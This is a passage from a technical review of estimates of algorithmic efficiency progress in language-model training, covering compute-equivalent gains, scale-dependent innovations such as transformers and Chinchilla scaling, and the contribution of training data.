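This figure is implausible. The two models were released a month apart, but the companies had been developing their methods independently for years and made different choices about how much to spend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* suggests that market pressure led OpenAI to release GPT-5 without taking the time to use more compute. It adds that OpenAI's total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

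Errors in the compute figures have the same effect. Even estimates that Epoch AI grades "confident" can be wrong by a factor of three. If two equally efficient models came out a month apart, and the estimate for the earlier one was three times too high, efficiency would appear to improve by 3¹², or about 530,000×, a year. Over four years, the same error would change the annual rate by a factor of only about 1.3. Long lines are therefore much more reliable than short ones, but most lines for the strongest models are short. Scher's line at 45 points, for example, covers less than seven months.

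The approach also tends to select underestimates, because it keeps whichever model appears to have used the least compute. One estimate that is far too low can pull a whole line down, while one that is too high usually has no effect unless it belongs to the first model on the line. Scher corrected some database entries for this reason. He also recalculated each line leaving out one model at a time, and most of the steep lines stayed steep.

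### Catching up is easier than leading

Scher's rates describe catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Effective compute depends on frontier progress, which is how much more compute the old method would need to match the best new model. Researchers usually have to estimate that from the slope of the old method's line.

If a better method moved the whole line to the left by the same distance, the two rates would be equal. There are several reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. A developer that is catching up knows the capability is possible and may know roughly how someone else achieved it. It can also train on text from a model that already has the capability, which a developer at the frontier can't do. The first model to reach a level may also have used compute inefficiently, because its developer made up for weaker methods with a very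 large training run. However, catch-up could be slower if the newest methods help most at the largest scale.

Multiplying catch-up progress by growth in physical compute may therefore overstate effective compute, possibly by a lot. For example, if methods contributed 60× a year and physical compute 5×, effective compute would grow 300× a year, or about 8 billion-fold in four years.

We can test this against the Rosetta Stone results. If C = k × log F + b, a year's rise in frontier capability means that effective compute grew by a factor of e^(rise/k). Dividing that factor by 5, the yearly growth in physical compute at the frontier, gives the growth due to better methods. The table uses Rosetta Stone's average rise of 0.55 units a year and its separate rates for before and after April 2024.

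| Rise in capability per year | k | Growth in effective compute | Part due to better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (before April 2024) | 0.168 | 8× | 1.6× |
| 0.55 (whole period) | 0.20 | 16× | 3× |
| 0.55 (whole period) | 0.168 | 26× | 5× |
| 0.55 (whole period) | 0.12 | 98× | 20× |
| 0.69 (since April 2024) | 0.168 | 60× | 12× |
| 0.69 (since April 2024) | 0.12 | 310× | 62× |

A frontier rate of 60× requires both the lowest value of k and the faster recent trend. A rate between 3× and 20× fits much more easily. The calculation is rough because the 5× figure describes the trend in physical compute since 2020 and may not hold for each period separately.

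The table also suggests that methods have improved faster since early 2024, but the evidence for an acceleration is not strong. Capability grew 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the doubling the team had set as its threshold. When the team tested its procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale with different units, also suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But reasoning models use more compute to answer each question, so not all of the faster rise is a gain in training efficiency.

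### Other evidence on the rate

#### An old model and a new one at the same compute

Comparing two models released years apart avoids the problem of short lines. GPT-3 (2020) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (August 2025), a small reasoning model, used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, the collection of exam-style questions. Epoch AI uses the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's successors needed for each improvement on MMLU, and from this estimates that methods improved by 2× to 5× a year.

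Over five years and three months, 2× a year compounds to about 40× and 5× a year to nearly 5,000×, so this comparison leaves the total gain uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred. It also covers only one pair of models and one test. The advantage of gpt-oss-20b includes any gains from better data and reasoning training, which the comparison can't separate out. The compute figures for OpenAI's larger models are uncertain too, but a tenfold error in compute would change the yearly rate by only about 1.6× over this period.

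#### The price of running models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast the price of a given benchmark score has fallen. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token on offer at the time, and fitted

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

where performance is the benchmark score after a transformation that spreads out values near 0 and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in price at the same performance. Counting tokens matters because a reasoning model can have a low price per token and still be expensive to use. The prices run from April 2024 to October 2025.

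They kept only models that improved on earlier ones in either score or price. For these models, the price fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7× a year on a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. Some of that decline comes from competition between companies, so they repeated the analysis for open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers. Prices for these fell 4.6× a year on the science questions and 4.7× on the mathematics. Finally, they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they estimated at 30% a year. This left annual declines of 3.2× on the science questions (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8×) and 3.3× on the mathematics (1.4 to 7.9×).

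The hardware adjustment makes little difference. If computing power per dollar rises by 50% a year, Epoch AI's more recent figure, both rates come out at 3.1×. The choice of models matters far more. With all open-weight models included, the adjusted rate is 1.9× a year on the mathematics and 0.85× on the science questions, which would mean that models became slightly less efficient on the latter. Gundlach and colleagues argue that many developers were aiming for something other than a cheap score on these tests, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means the 3× rate applies to the best combinations of price and performance, not to typical models.

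These estimates don't use training compute, so errors in Epoch AI's compute database can't affect them. They track the cost of running a model, which can fall while training compute rises. If models are trained compute-optimally, with model size growing as the square root of compute, a 3× fall in running costs would mean about a 9× fall in training compute. But if the cheaper model is a small one trained far past that optimum, it could take more compute to train.

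*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) takes a more favourable view. It treats the similar rates for training and running models as agreement between two measurements of efficiency. Its pooled estimate gives half the weight to *The Price of Progress* and a sixth to each of three others. This weighting may be reasonable for the paper's purpose, since it considers the efficiency of running models the ideal measure, but it is less suitable for estimating effective compute.

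#### A guess from inside a laboratory

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". Unlike outside researchers, he can see the results of a leading company's unpublished training runs. But his guess may also reflect the published estimates, which he had presumably read.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Amodei's guess with the loss-based and price-based estimates. Their halving times are 6 months, 8 months and 7½ months, respectively. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the loss-based study measured pre-training up to 2023, while *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of getting answers in 2024 and 2025. If methods did improve faster after 2023, the rates from the two periods should differ.

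### The estimates together

Ho's newsletter also lists a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which the table includes. Rates are factors per year.

| Estimate | Method | Data | Rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Formula fitted to losses | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | 3× | 1.5 to 64× (95% interval) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main approach | k from three model families, then the rise in b | Frontier models without distillation | 6× | 1 to 50× (across the families' 95% intervals) |
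| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct observation | Lines through the cheapest models | Ten overlapping bands of capability | 10× | 2 to 400× (across bands) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression | Capability on compute and release date | Models with compute estimates | 20× | 7 to 40× (95% interval) |
| MIRI, weighted average | Lines through the cheapest models | Models from 2023–2025 | 60× | 2 to 30,000× (across lines) |
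| MIRI, median | Lines through the cheapest models | Models from 2023–2025 | 16× | 2 to 30,000× (across lines) |
| MIRI, Scher's overall expectation | Judgement | Scher's study and earlier work | 20× | 2 to 200× (80% interval) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2 to 40× (95% interval) |
| Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 | Same compute, different scores | Two models and one benchmark | 2 to 5× | none given |
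| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices at fixed performance | Open-weight models, 2024–2025, running costs | 3.2× | 1.5 to 6.8× (90% interval) |
| Amodei | Guess | Not stated | 4× | none given |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Judgement | Published estimates, with post-training | 10× | 2 to 50× (80% interval) |

The rows are not fully independent. The Rosetta Stone study and Scher's both use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, and their benchmarks overlap. *The Price of Progress* uses Epoch AI's benchmark results. An error in the shared data, such as underestimating the compute of recent models, would bias several of the rates in the same direction.

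In February 2026, Ho published his best guess for progress in all stages of training, including post-training, which the studies capture only partly. His interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2× to 50×. He doubts that so many approaches would all give fast rates by coincidence, but he describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and warns that his guess might be different on another day. A rate of several-fold a year seems well supported. The evidence for a rate of 10× rather than 5× is much weaker, particularly for the frontier.

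In November 2026, after all of these estimates had come out, Epoch AI switched its capability index to a Bayesian model, which gives "better-justified uncertainty estimates" for each model's score, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Better error estimates could help to show whether the LLaMA families really differ in k or their scores are just noisy. They won't provide the training compute figures that companies don't disclose, and researchers will still have to choose between measuring catch-up and measuring the frontier.

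Ho also finds his own figure hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. Almost six years passed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from December 2024. At 10× a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two models have broadly similar designs. He thinks better training data explains part of the gain. Another part may come from a few older innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger.

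## Why efficiency gains depend on scale and on the model chosen for comparison

An innovation that saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs has no single compute-equivalent gain. The gain might be 5× in a small experiment and 500× in the year's largest run, and it would keep growing as developers bought more chips, even if nobody improved the method further. Analysts who compare each new model with an old method would record that growth as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the measured progress in language models since 2012 arose this way.

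### When a single multiplier is enough

Suppose that the loss of two methods, after subtracting the unavoidable part, falls as a power of training compute C:

old method: loss = P × C^−a

new method: loss = Q × C^−b

P and Q are constants, and the exponents a and b set how quickly each method improves with compute. If the old method uses C and the new one reaches the same loss with C/f, then

P × C^−a = Q × (C/f)^−b

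Solving for f gives the compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale:

f(C) = (P/Q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

The gain is constant only if a = b, in which case the two methods plot as parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If b is larger than a, the lines spread apart and the gain grows without limit as scale increases. If b is smaller, the gain shrinks with scale until the old method becomes better.

In this formula, C is the compute of the old method. Effective compute is instead the amount the old method would need to match a new run of known size. The gain then grows as C^(b/a − 1), where C is now the new run's compute. Both formulas describe the same two lines. Gundlach and colleagues found a = 0.067 for LSTMs and b = 0.093 for transformers, so the gain grows as the 0.28 power of the LSTM's compute, or the 0.39 power of the transformer's.

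The effective compute of the new run is the gain multiplied by C. It grows as C^(b/a), or C^1.39 for these two designs, so ten times as much physical compute counts as about 24 times as much effective compute.

The same problem arises with capability scores, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that k, the capability gained from extra compute, stays the same as methods improve. The k values for its three LLaMA families show no sign of rising over time, but they are too noisy to rule out a rise.

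### Small gains in small models

Gundlach and colleagues first looked for gains in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
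| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions instead of the original encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

None of these changes doubles efficiency, and their combined gain is smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9× instead of 21.7× from the LSTM onwards, and 1.33× instead of 3.55× since 2017. Both shortfalls are a factor of about 2.7 because the longer list of changes includes the shorter one and the whole discrepancy comes from the later changes, so they aren't independent findings.

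Gundlach and colleagues then trained a "Retro Transformer", with four components reverted to older versions, at a range of sizes. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern transformer. They treat this gap as negligible, although over six orders of magnitude of compute it would nearly double the gain from the modern components. Over the same range, the gap between LSTMs and transformers would multiply the gain from switching to transformers more than 200-fold. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to the exponent, although training with plain gradient descent was less stable.

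### LSTMs against transformers

An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. This takes extra computation, but it lets the transformer process a whole passage at once during training.

To compare transformers with LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and trained every model on 40 tokens per parameter, to avoid stopping short of the best ratio of data to model size. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips.

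The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4, which takes more compute to reach. Extending the two fitted curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 gives a gain of about 77×.

Earlier evidence on whether designs differ in their exponents is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found steeper improvement for transformers than for LSTMs, but they cite others in which changing the architecture or optimizer barely affected the exponent. They tested the question directly on text. The gap between 7.9× and 29× is large enough that the gain almost certainly grows with scale within the range they tested, but how much it grows beyond that range is far less certain.

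### From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's

The second scale-dependent change needed no new architecture, only Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data in place of the one Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the earlier advice instead of measuring it. They converted Kaplan's recommendations into

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

They then put these values of N and D into the Chinchilla loss formula and calculated how much compute a model with the best balance of N and D would need to reach the same loss.

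They used the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published. The last column repeats the calculation with the corrected ones.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain with the original constants | Gain with the corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 10²² | 3.4× | 2.2× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× | 7.8× |

As compute increases, the gain first falls and then rises. The two recommendations nearly agree around 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Above that range, Kaplan's models get too little data, and the data penalty dominates their loss. With the original constants, that penalty falls as C^−0.076, while the loss of a balanced model falls as C^−0.154. By the general formula, the gain then grows as about C^0.51 at very large scale.

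As Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, developers may never have followed the advice that closely. For GPT-3's compute, the two formulas recommend about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, roughly three times GPT-3's actual size and a third of its data. With the original constants, rebalancing the recommended model's parameters and data would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 11, compared with a factor of 3 for the actual GPT-3.

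### Rebuilding the total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results to see how much of the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues the results could explain. They assumed that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year and calculated the gain over LSTMs at the compute reached in 2023. They also included a 2× gain from mixture-of-experts designs, based on published comparisons, and reduced the gains from small components to allow for interactions.

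The latest version of the paper estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360×. Replacing LSTMs with transformers that use Kaplan's balance of model size and training data gives 352×, and moving to Chinchilla's balance multiplies that by 3.7. Together, these two scale-dependent changes give about 1,300×, which is 88% of the total measured in orders of magnitude. Everything else contributes the remaining factor of 2.6.

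Other totals are in circulation because the results changed between versions.

| Version | Period ends | Total gain | Share from the two scale-dependent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2025 | 21,400× | 91% |
| First version | 2023 | 6,930× | 89% |
| Latest version | 2023 | 3,360× | 88% |

Gundlach and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026, and the conference listing still gives the first version's figure of 6,930×. The 91% in MIT FutureTech's summary is also from that version. The 21,400× figure covers two more years than the 22,000× estimate by Ho and colleagues, so the two shouldn't be compared, even though they happen to be close.

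In the latest version, the reconstruction falls short of 22,000× by a factor of 6.5, though it covers about 80% of the orders of magnitude. Using the corrected Chinchilla constants would lower the total further, to about 2,100×. Better data and omitted innovations might explain the remaining gap, but the original estimate is uncertain by far more than a factor of 6.5.

The reconstruction also describes a typical notable model, not a frontier one. MIT FutureTech estimates that such a model used 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2025, which implies about 10²² FLOP in 2023. GPT-4 used roughly 2,000 times the 2023 figure.

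Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows that much of the first version's total depends on growing compute. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 drops from 21,400× to 155×, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Even at this slower average rate, progress was not steady, because almost all of the 155× comes from the single switch to transformers.

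### Extrapolating from two points

Small changes in the measurements have large effects on these totals. The first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues gave a gain of 6.3× where the transformer used about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26× at a lower loss, which took the transformer about 3 × 10¹⁶. A power law through these two points has an exponent of

log(26/6.3) / log(30) ≈ 0.42

The table starts from the second point and extends the line to larger scales, with slightly different exponents.

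| Exponent | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain at 10²¹ FLOP | Gain at 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 220× | 1,200× | 6,700× |
| 0.42 | 300× | 2,100× | 14,000× |
| 0.47 | 400× | 3,500× | 30,000× |

An 18% error in either measured gain would be enough to change the exponent by 0.05, which changes the gain at 10²³ FLOP by a factor of about two. In the latest version of the paper, for example, the gains at the same two losses are 7.9× and 29×, both higher than before. If the transformer's compute at those losses is unchanged, the exponent falls to 0.38, and the gain at 10²³ FLOP falls from about 14,000× to 9,000×.

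Gundlach and colleagues ran a similar test, making the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed only the exponent, which also changes the losses predicted for runs they had already done, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first range is more sensible because it keeps the curves consistent with the experiments. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, so the evidence that they dominate is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

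### Progress against one reference and none against another

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the choice of reference method can determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculated efficiency growth for mixture-of-experts models that use the same method and differ only in scale. They found growth of 63% a year when they compared the models with LSTMs, and none when they compared them with ordinary transformers.

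The 63% comes from the growth in compute. If training compute rises 4.1× a year and the gain grows as roughly the 0.35 power of compute, the gain rises by 4.1^0.35, or about 1.64× a year. When the comparison is with transformers balanced in Kaplan's way, the growth rate isn't constant, because the gain grows faster as models get larger.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how this can affect estimates made from past models. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold in that time, an analyst using LSTMs as the reference will estimate algorithmic progress of about 39% a year, even though the methods stayed the same after the switch.

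It is less clear how much this affected the results of Ho and colleagues, who didn't compare each model with an LSTM. Their main formula uses the same exponents for every design, so if later models mostly have more compute, the date term will absorb some of the advantage that transformers gain with scale. The size of the effect depends on how many small models from later years are in the data, because those would show that methods had not improved at small scale.

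The choice of reference model changes the measured growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Physical compute, C, grew by about 4.0 orders of magnitude between them. Measured against an LSTM, effective compute grows as C^1.39, so the same increase counts as 5.6 orders of magnitude, even if OpenAI did not improve its methods. The extra 1.6 orders of magnitude would fall within Aschenbrenner's range of 1 to 2 for algorithmic gains.

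But GPT-2 was already a transformer, so its recipe is the natural reference for that comparison. By the reconstruction for 2023, the changes since the first transformers are worth 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10×, if GPT-2's recipe followed Kaplan's balance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which claims no expertise in training language models, reaches a similar figure by judgement. It puts all improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, better data and a few other categories, at probably under 10×. Both figures would put the algorithmic contribution at about one order of magnitude, the bottom of Aschenbrenner's range, although OpenAI's unpublished methods and better data could add to it.

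### Effective compute after a change of paradigm

The further a new method moves from its reference, the less the measured efficiency gain corresponds to a training run that anyone could carry out. The curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues imply that an LSTM would need roughly 10³⁰ FLOP to match a transformer trained with GPT-4's compute, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run with a public estimate. The figure can't be checked, and nobody would choose to train an LSTM with that much compute.

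In some cases the efficiency gain cannot be calculated, because the old method stops improving before it reaches the new one's performance. This could easily happen with a capability that the old design's structure prevents it from having.

If a future paradigm improved much more with each increase in compute than current methods do, it could raise effective compute by ten orders of magnitude in today's units but only two in its own. Both numbers would be correct. The first compares the new models with what current methods could achieve at an impossibly large scale. The second is more useful for deciding how much compute to spend on the new method.

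Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem when products disappear from shops, so they regularly update the reference basket. Analysts could do the same by comparing each year's method with the previous year's at the scale in use that year, then multiplying the gains. The switch from LSTMs to transformers would then count once, as a gain of perhaps 77× at 2017's scale, and wouldn't reappear as progress in later years. The total would depend less on extrapolating obsolete methods, but it would no longer show how a current model compares with one from 2012.

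### Layer normalisation and multi-query attention

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, tried to sort innovations by how much compute they need. It calls an innovation "compute-independent" if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and "compute-dependent" if it has little effect or even hurts performance at low compute but helps a lot at high compute.

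They trained two versions of a small GPT-2-style model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. For each innovation, they counted how many steps the altered model needed to match the unaltered model's final loss. If it never matched that loss, they compared how many steps both models took to reach the altered model's best loss.

Layer normalisation keeps the values inside the model within a steady range. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some data between parts of the attention mechanism, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones.

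| Innovation | Classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The three above together | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

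Sanderson and colleagues say these results support their classification. The compute-independent changes helped at both sizes, while the other two made the small model worse and did almost no harm to the larger one.

The results fit these labels poorly, though. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so those changes also seem to depend on scale, with gains that shrink as the model grows. Neither of the compute-dependent changes gave any benefit in the larger model, and an upward trend between two nearby sizes is weak evidence of large gains at the frontier.

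The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. The reported losses with multi-query attention (3.535) and sparse attention (3.418) are both lower than the unaltered model's (3.542). Under the study's definition, a model that reaches a lower loss than the unaltered one within the same number of steps should have a gain above 1, but the reported gains are 0.93 and 0.96. Either the losses or the gains must be wrong, so these two results are weak evidence.

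Sanderson and colleagues found that the combined gain from three changes was close to the product of their separate gains. In the smaller model, the product is 3.65× and the measured combined gain is 3.48×. In the larger one, the figures are 1.92× and 1.80×. Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger shortfall, but they removed parts from a modern design, while Sanderson and colleagues added parts to an older one. Whether gains multiply may depend on which parts an experimenter combines and which design the experiment starts from.

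Sanderson and colleagues used published translation results to estimate that the transformer improved efficiency by 20 to 50×. The original transformer matched the best earlier system on English-to-French translation with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain of about 23×. A larger version performed about as well as an ensemble of models that had used 52 times as much compute. The estimate is somewhat below the 77× that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated for 2017, but it comes from models of a realistic size for the time, which makes the extrapolation as far as 2017 more believable.

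### Objections to the extrapolation

The largest transformers trained by Gundlach and colleagues used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so reaching the 2023 level means extending their curve by almost five orders of magnitude. The LSTM curve has to be extended further because LSTMs need more compute to reach the same loss. If the gain is around 1,300×, the comparison depends on extrapolating to an LSTM trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest one they tested. Kaplan and colleagues' advice failed when extrapolated over a smaller range.

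The LSTMs may also have had worse settings. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published guidance on scaling LSTMs. Removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Based on the fitted LSTM exponent, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which matches the measured gap between LSTMs and transformers at a loss of 5.3. A setting that helped larger LSTMs more than smaller ones could narrow the gap in exponents.

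Gundlach and colleagues accept that such "golden" settings might exist, but they tuned both designs in the same way, and LSTMs with two layers did worse than those with one at every size they tried. Their transformer exponent also agrees with a separate study of small models, which found values from 0.092 to 0.106. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies a steeper exponent of 0.154, with different text and tokenization. The gain's growth rate depends on the ratio of the transformer and LSTM exponents, so the steeper value doesn't by itself imply a different rate, but nobody has measured the LSTM's exponent under those conditions.

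Other critics think the scale-dependent share is too low. Forethought objects to treating mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2×, and cites two scaling studies in which the gain grows with compute. It is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ in the other. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's summary reads a third study as showing a gain of 3× when one in eight experts is active and 6× when one in 32 is, provided each model gets enough data. A gain of 7× to 20× would raise the reconstructed total to between 12,000× and 34,000×, a range that includes the original estimate of 22,000×. But few of the models behind that estimate used mixture-of-experts, so the better match could be a coincidence.

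The experiments also leave out much of what developers changed. Gundlach and colleagues used one dataset, so they could not measure the effect of better data. They also trained on passages of only 128 tokens, so they could not test the methods that make long texts practical. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes it as suspicious that the first version explained almost all of the original estimate despite these omissions. The total in the latest version is lower, so the omitted changes could account for part of the remainder.

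Researchers also disagree about how developers find scale-dependent innovations. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that a laboratory needs a lot of compute to recognise them, because they look unpromising in small tests. Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed although fewer groups can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s. The LSTM results partly support Davidson, since the transformer's growing advantage was visible in experiments that took eight old chips three days, but the researchers who ran them already knew which design to test.

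The reconstruction is based on two large scale-dependent changes in over a decade. Commenters on MIT FutureTech's summary drew opposite conclusions from them. One expected methods to achieve little without more compute, while another thought a third such change could transform the field. Two events are too few to estimate how often such changes occur or how large the next one might be.

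## Data quality, distillation and post-training

Scale-dependent innovations may explain part of the apparently rapid improvement in training methods. The other possible explanations are better training text, distillation from larger models into smaller ones, and post-training. These three lie outside the core training algorithm, but they reduce the training compute needed for a given test score, so estimates based on test scores count them as algorithmic efficiency.

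### The case for better data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that analysts should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. Analysts usually call everything except compute "algorithmic progress", but he thinks better data is the largest part of it. In his main example, which compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, released almost two years earlier, despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. He attributes most of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which includes a great deal of synthetic text (text written by other models) on mathematics, code and factual questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages.

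The comparison between Qwen3-8B and Llama 2 7B reflects the quantity of training data as well as its quality. Qwen3 processed 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 only 2 trillion, so Qwen3 also used about 20 times as much training compute. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3's performance using Llama 2's kind of data would take many orders of magnitude more compute, but nobody has tried. He also expects Llama 2 to do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers. If he is right, the size of the gain depends on which skills people test.

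He also cites spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI laboratories. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Spending on that scale suggests the companies find data valuable, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. Millidge calls his case "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing it directly by training models with old and new recipes, each on both old and new data, using the same compute.

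Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment much like this. They took one public model recipe and one public training dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained combinations of them from scratch with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which its developers filtered from much larger web scrapes with a trained classifier. Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

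At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain over the six years, and better recipes gave 3.7×. Patel and Han describe this as 3.24 times more gain from data. The difference is smaller in orders of magnitude, 1.08 for data and 0.57 for recipes, so data supplied about two thirds of the combined gain.

Changing the recipe and the text together gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is less than the 44× product of the two separate gains. If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 recipe and text, data's share depends on the order of the changes. Changing the text first gives 12× and leaves 1.25× for the recipe, so data accounts for 92% of the combined gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Changing the recipe first leaves 4× for the text, or 52%.

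Patel and Han consider the two effects mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores don't necessarily multiply when converted to compute, since an extra point can take much more compute at one budget than at another.

They also give several reasons the result might not hold for frontier models. Their largest budget was about one two-millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Careful text selection helps small models most because they have little capacity to spare, while large models can train on worse text without much harm. Many recipe changes keep very large training runs from failing or make long texts practical to process, and these benefits hardly appear in small experiments. The choice of tests also affects the result. The Pile, which includes computer code, patents and medical papers,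 did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because that material helps little with English multiple-choice questions.

The experiment also leaves out the synthetic and expert-written data that Millidge emphasises, which could make data more important than Patel and Han found.

### Comparing datasets under a fixed recipe

*DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which researchers keep the training recipe fixed and change only the data. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on well-known web datasets got similar scores on a suite of basic language tests: 34.2 with C4, 35.0 with Dolma, 35.3 with RedPajama and 36.9 with RefinedWeb. Filtering RefinedWeb to create the project's own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, raised the score to 41.0.

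Gundlach and colleagues use these results to argue that data has contributed moderately. They accept a claimed tenfold efficiency gain for DCLM-Baseline, but note that most historical web datasets lie within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. For the years up to 2023, a factor of 3 would explain only half an order of magnitude of the estimated 22,000× gain.

*DataComp-LM* trained a small classifier to recognise text resembling good examples, then kept the top 10% of web text. The results depended heavily on the choice of examples. With Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, as OpenAI had used for GPT-3, the score was 37.5. With written instructions and answers, plus popular Reddit posts that explain things simply, it was 41.0. So the gain came partly from choosing text that looks more like questions and answers. *DataComp-LM* also searched the dataset for questions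 from two of the tests and deleted the matching questions and answer options. The scores didn't fall, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

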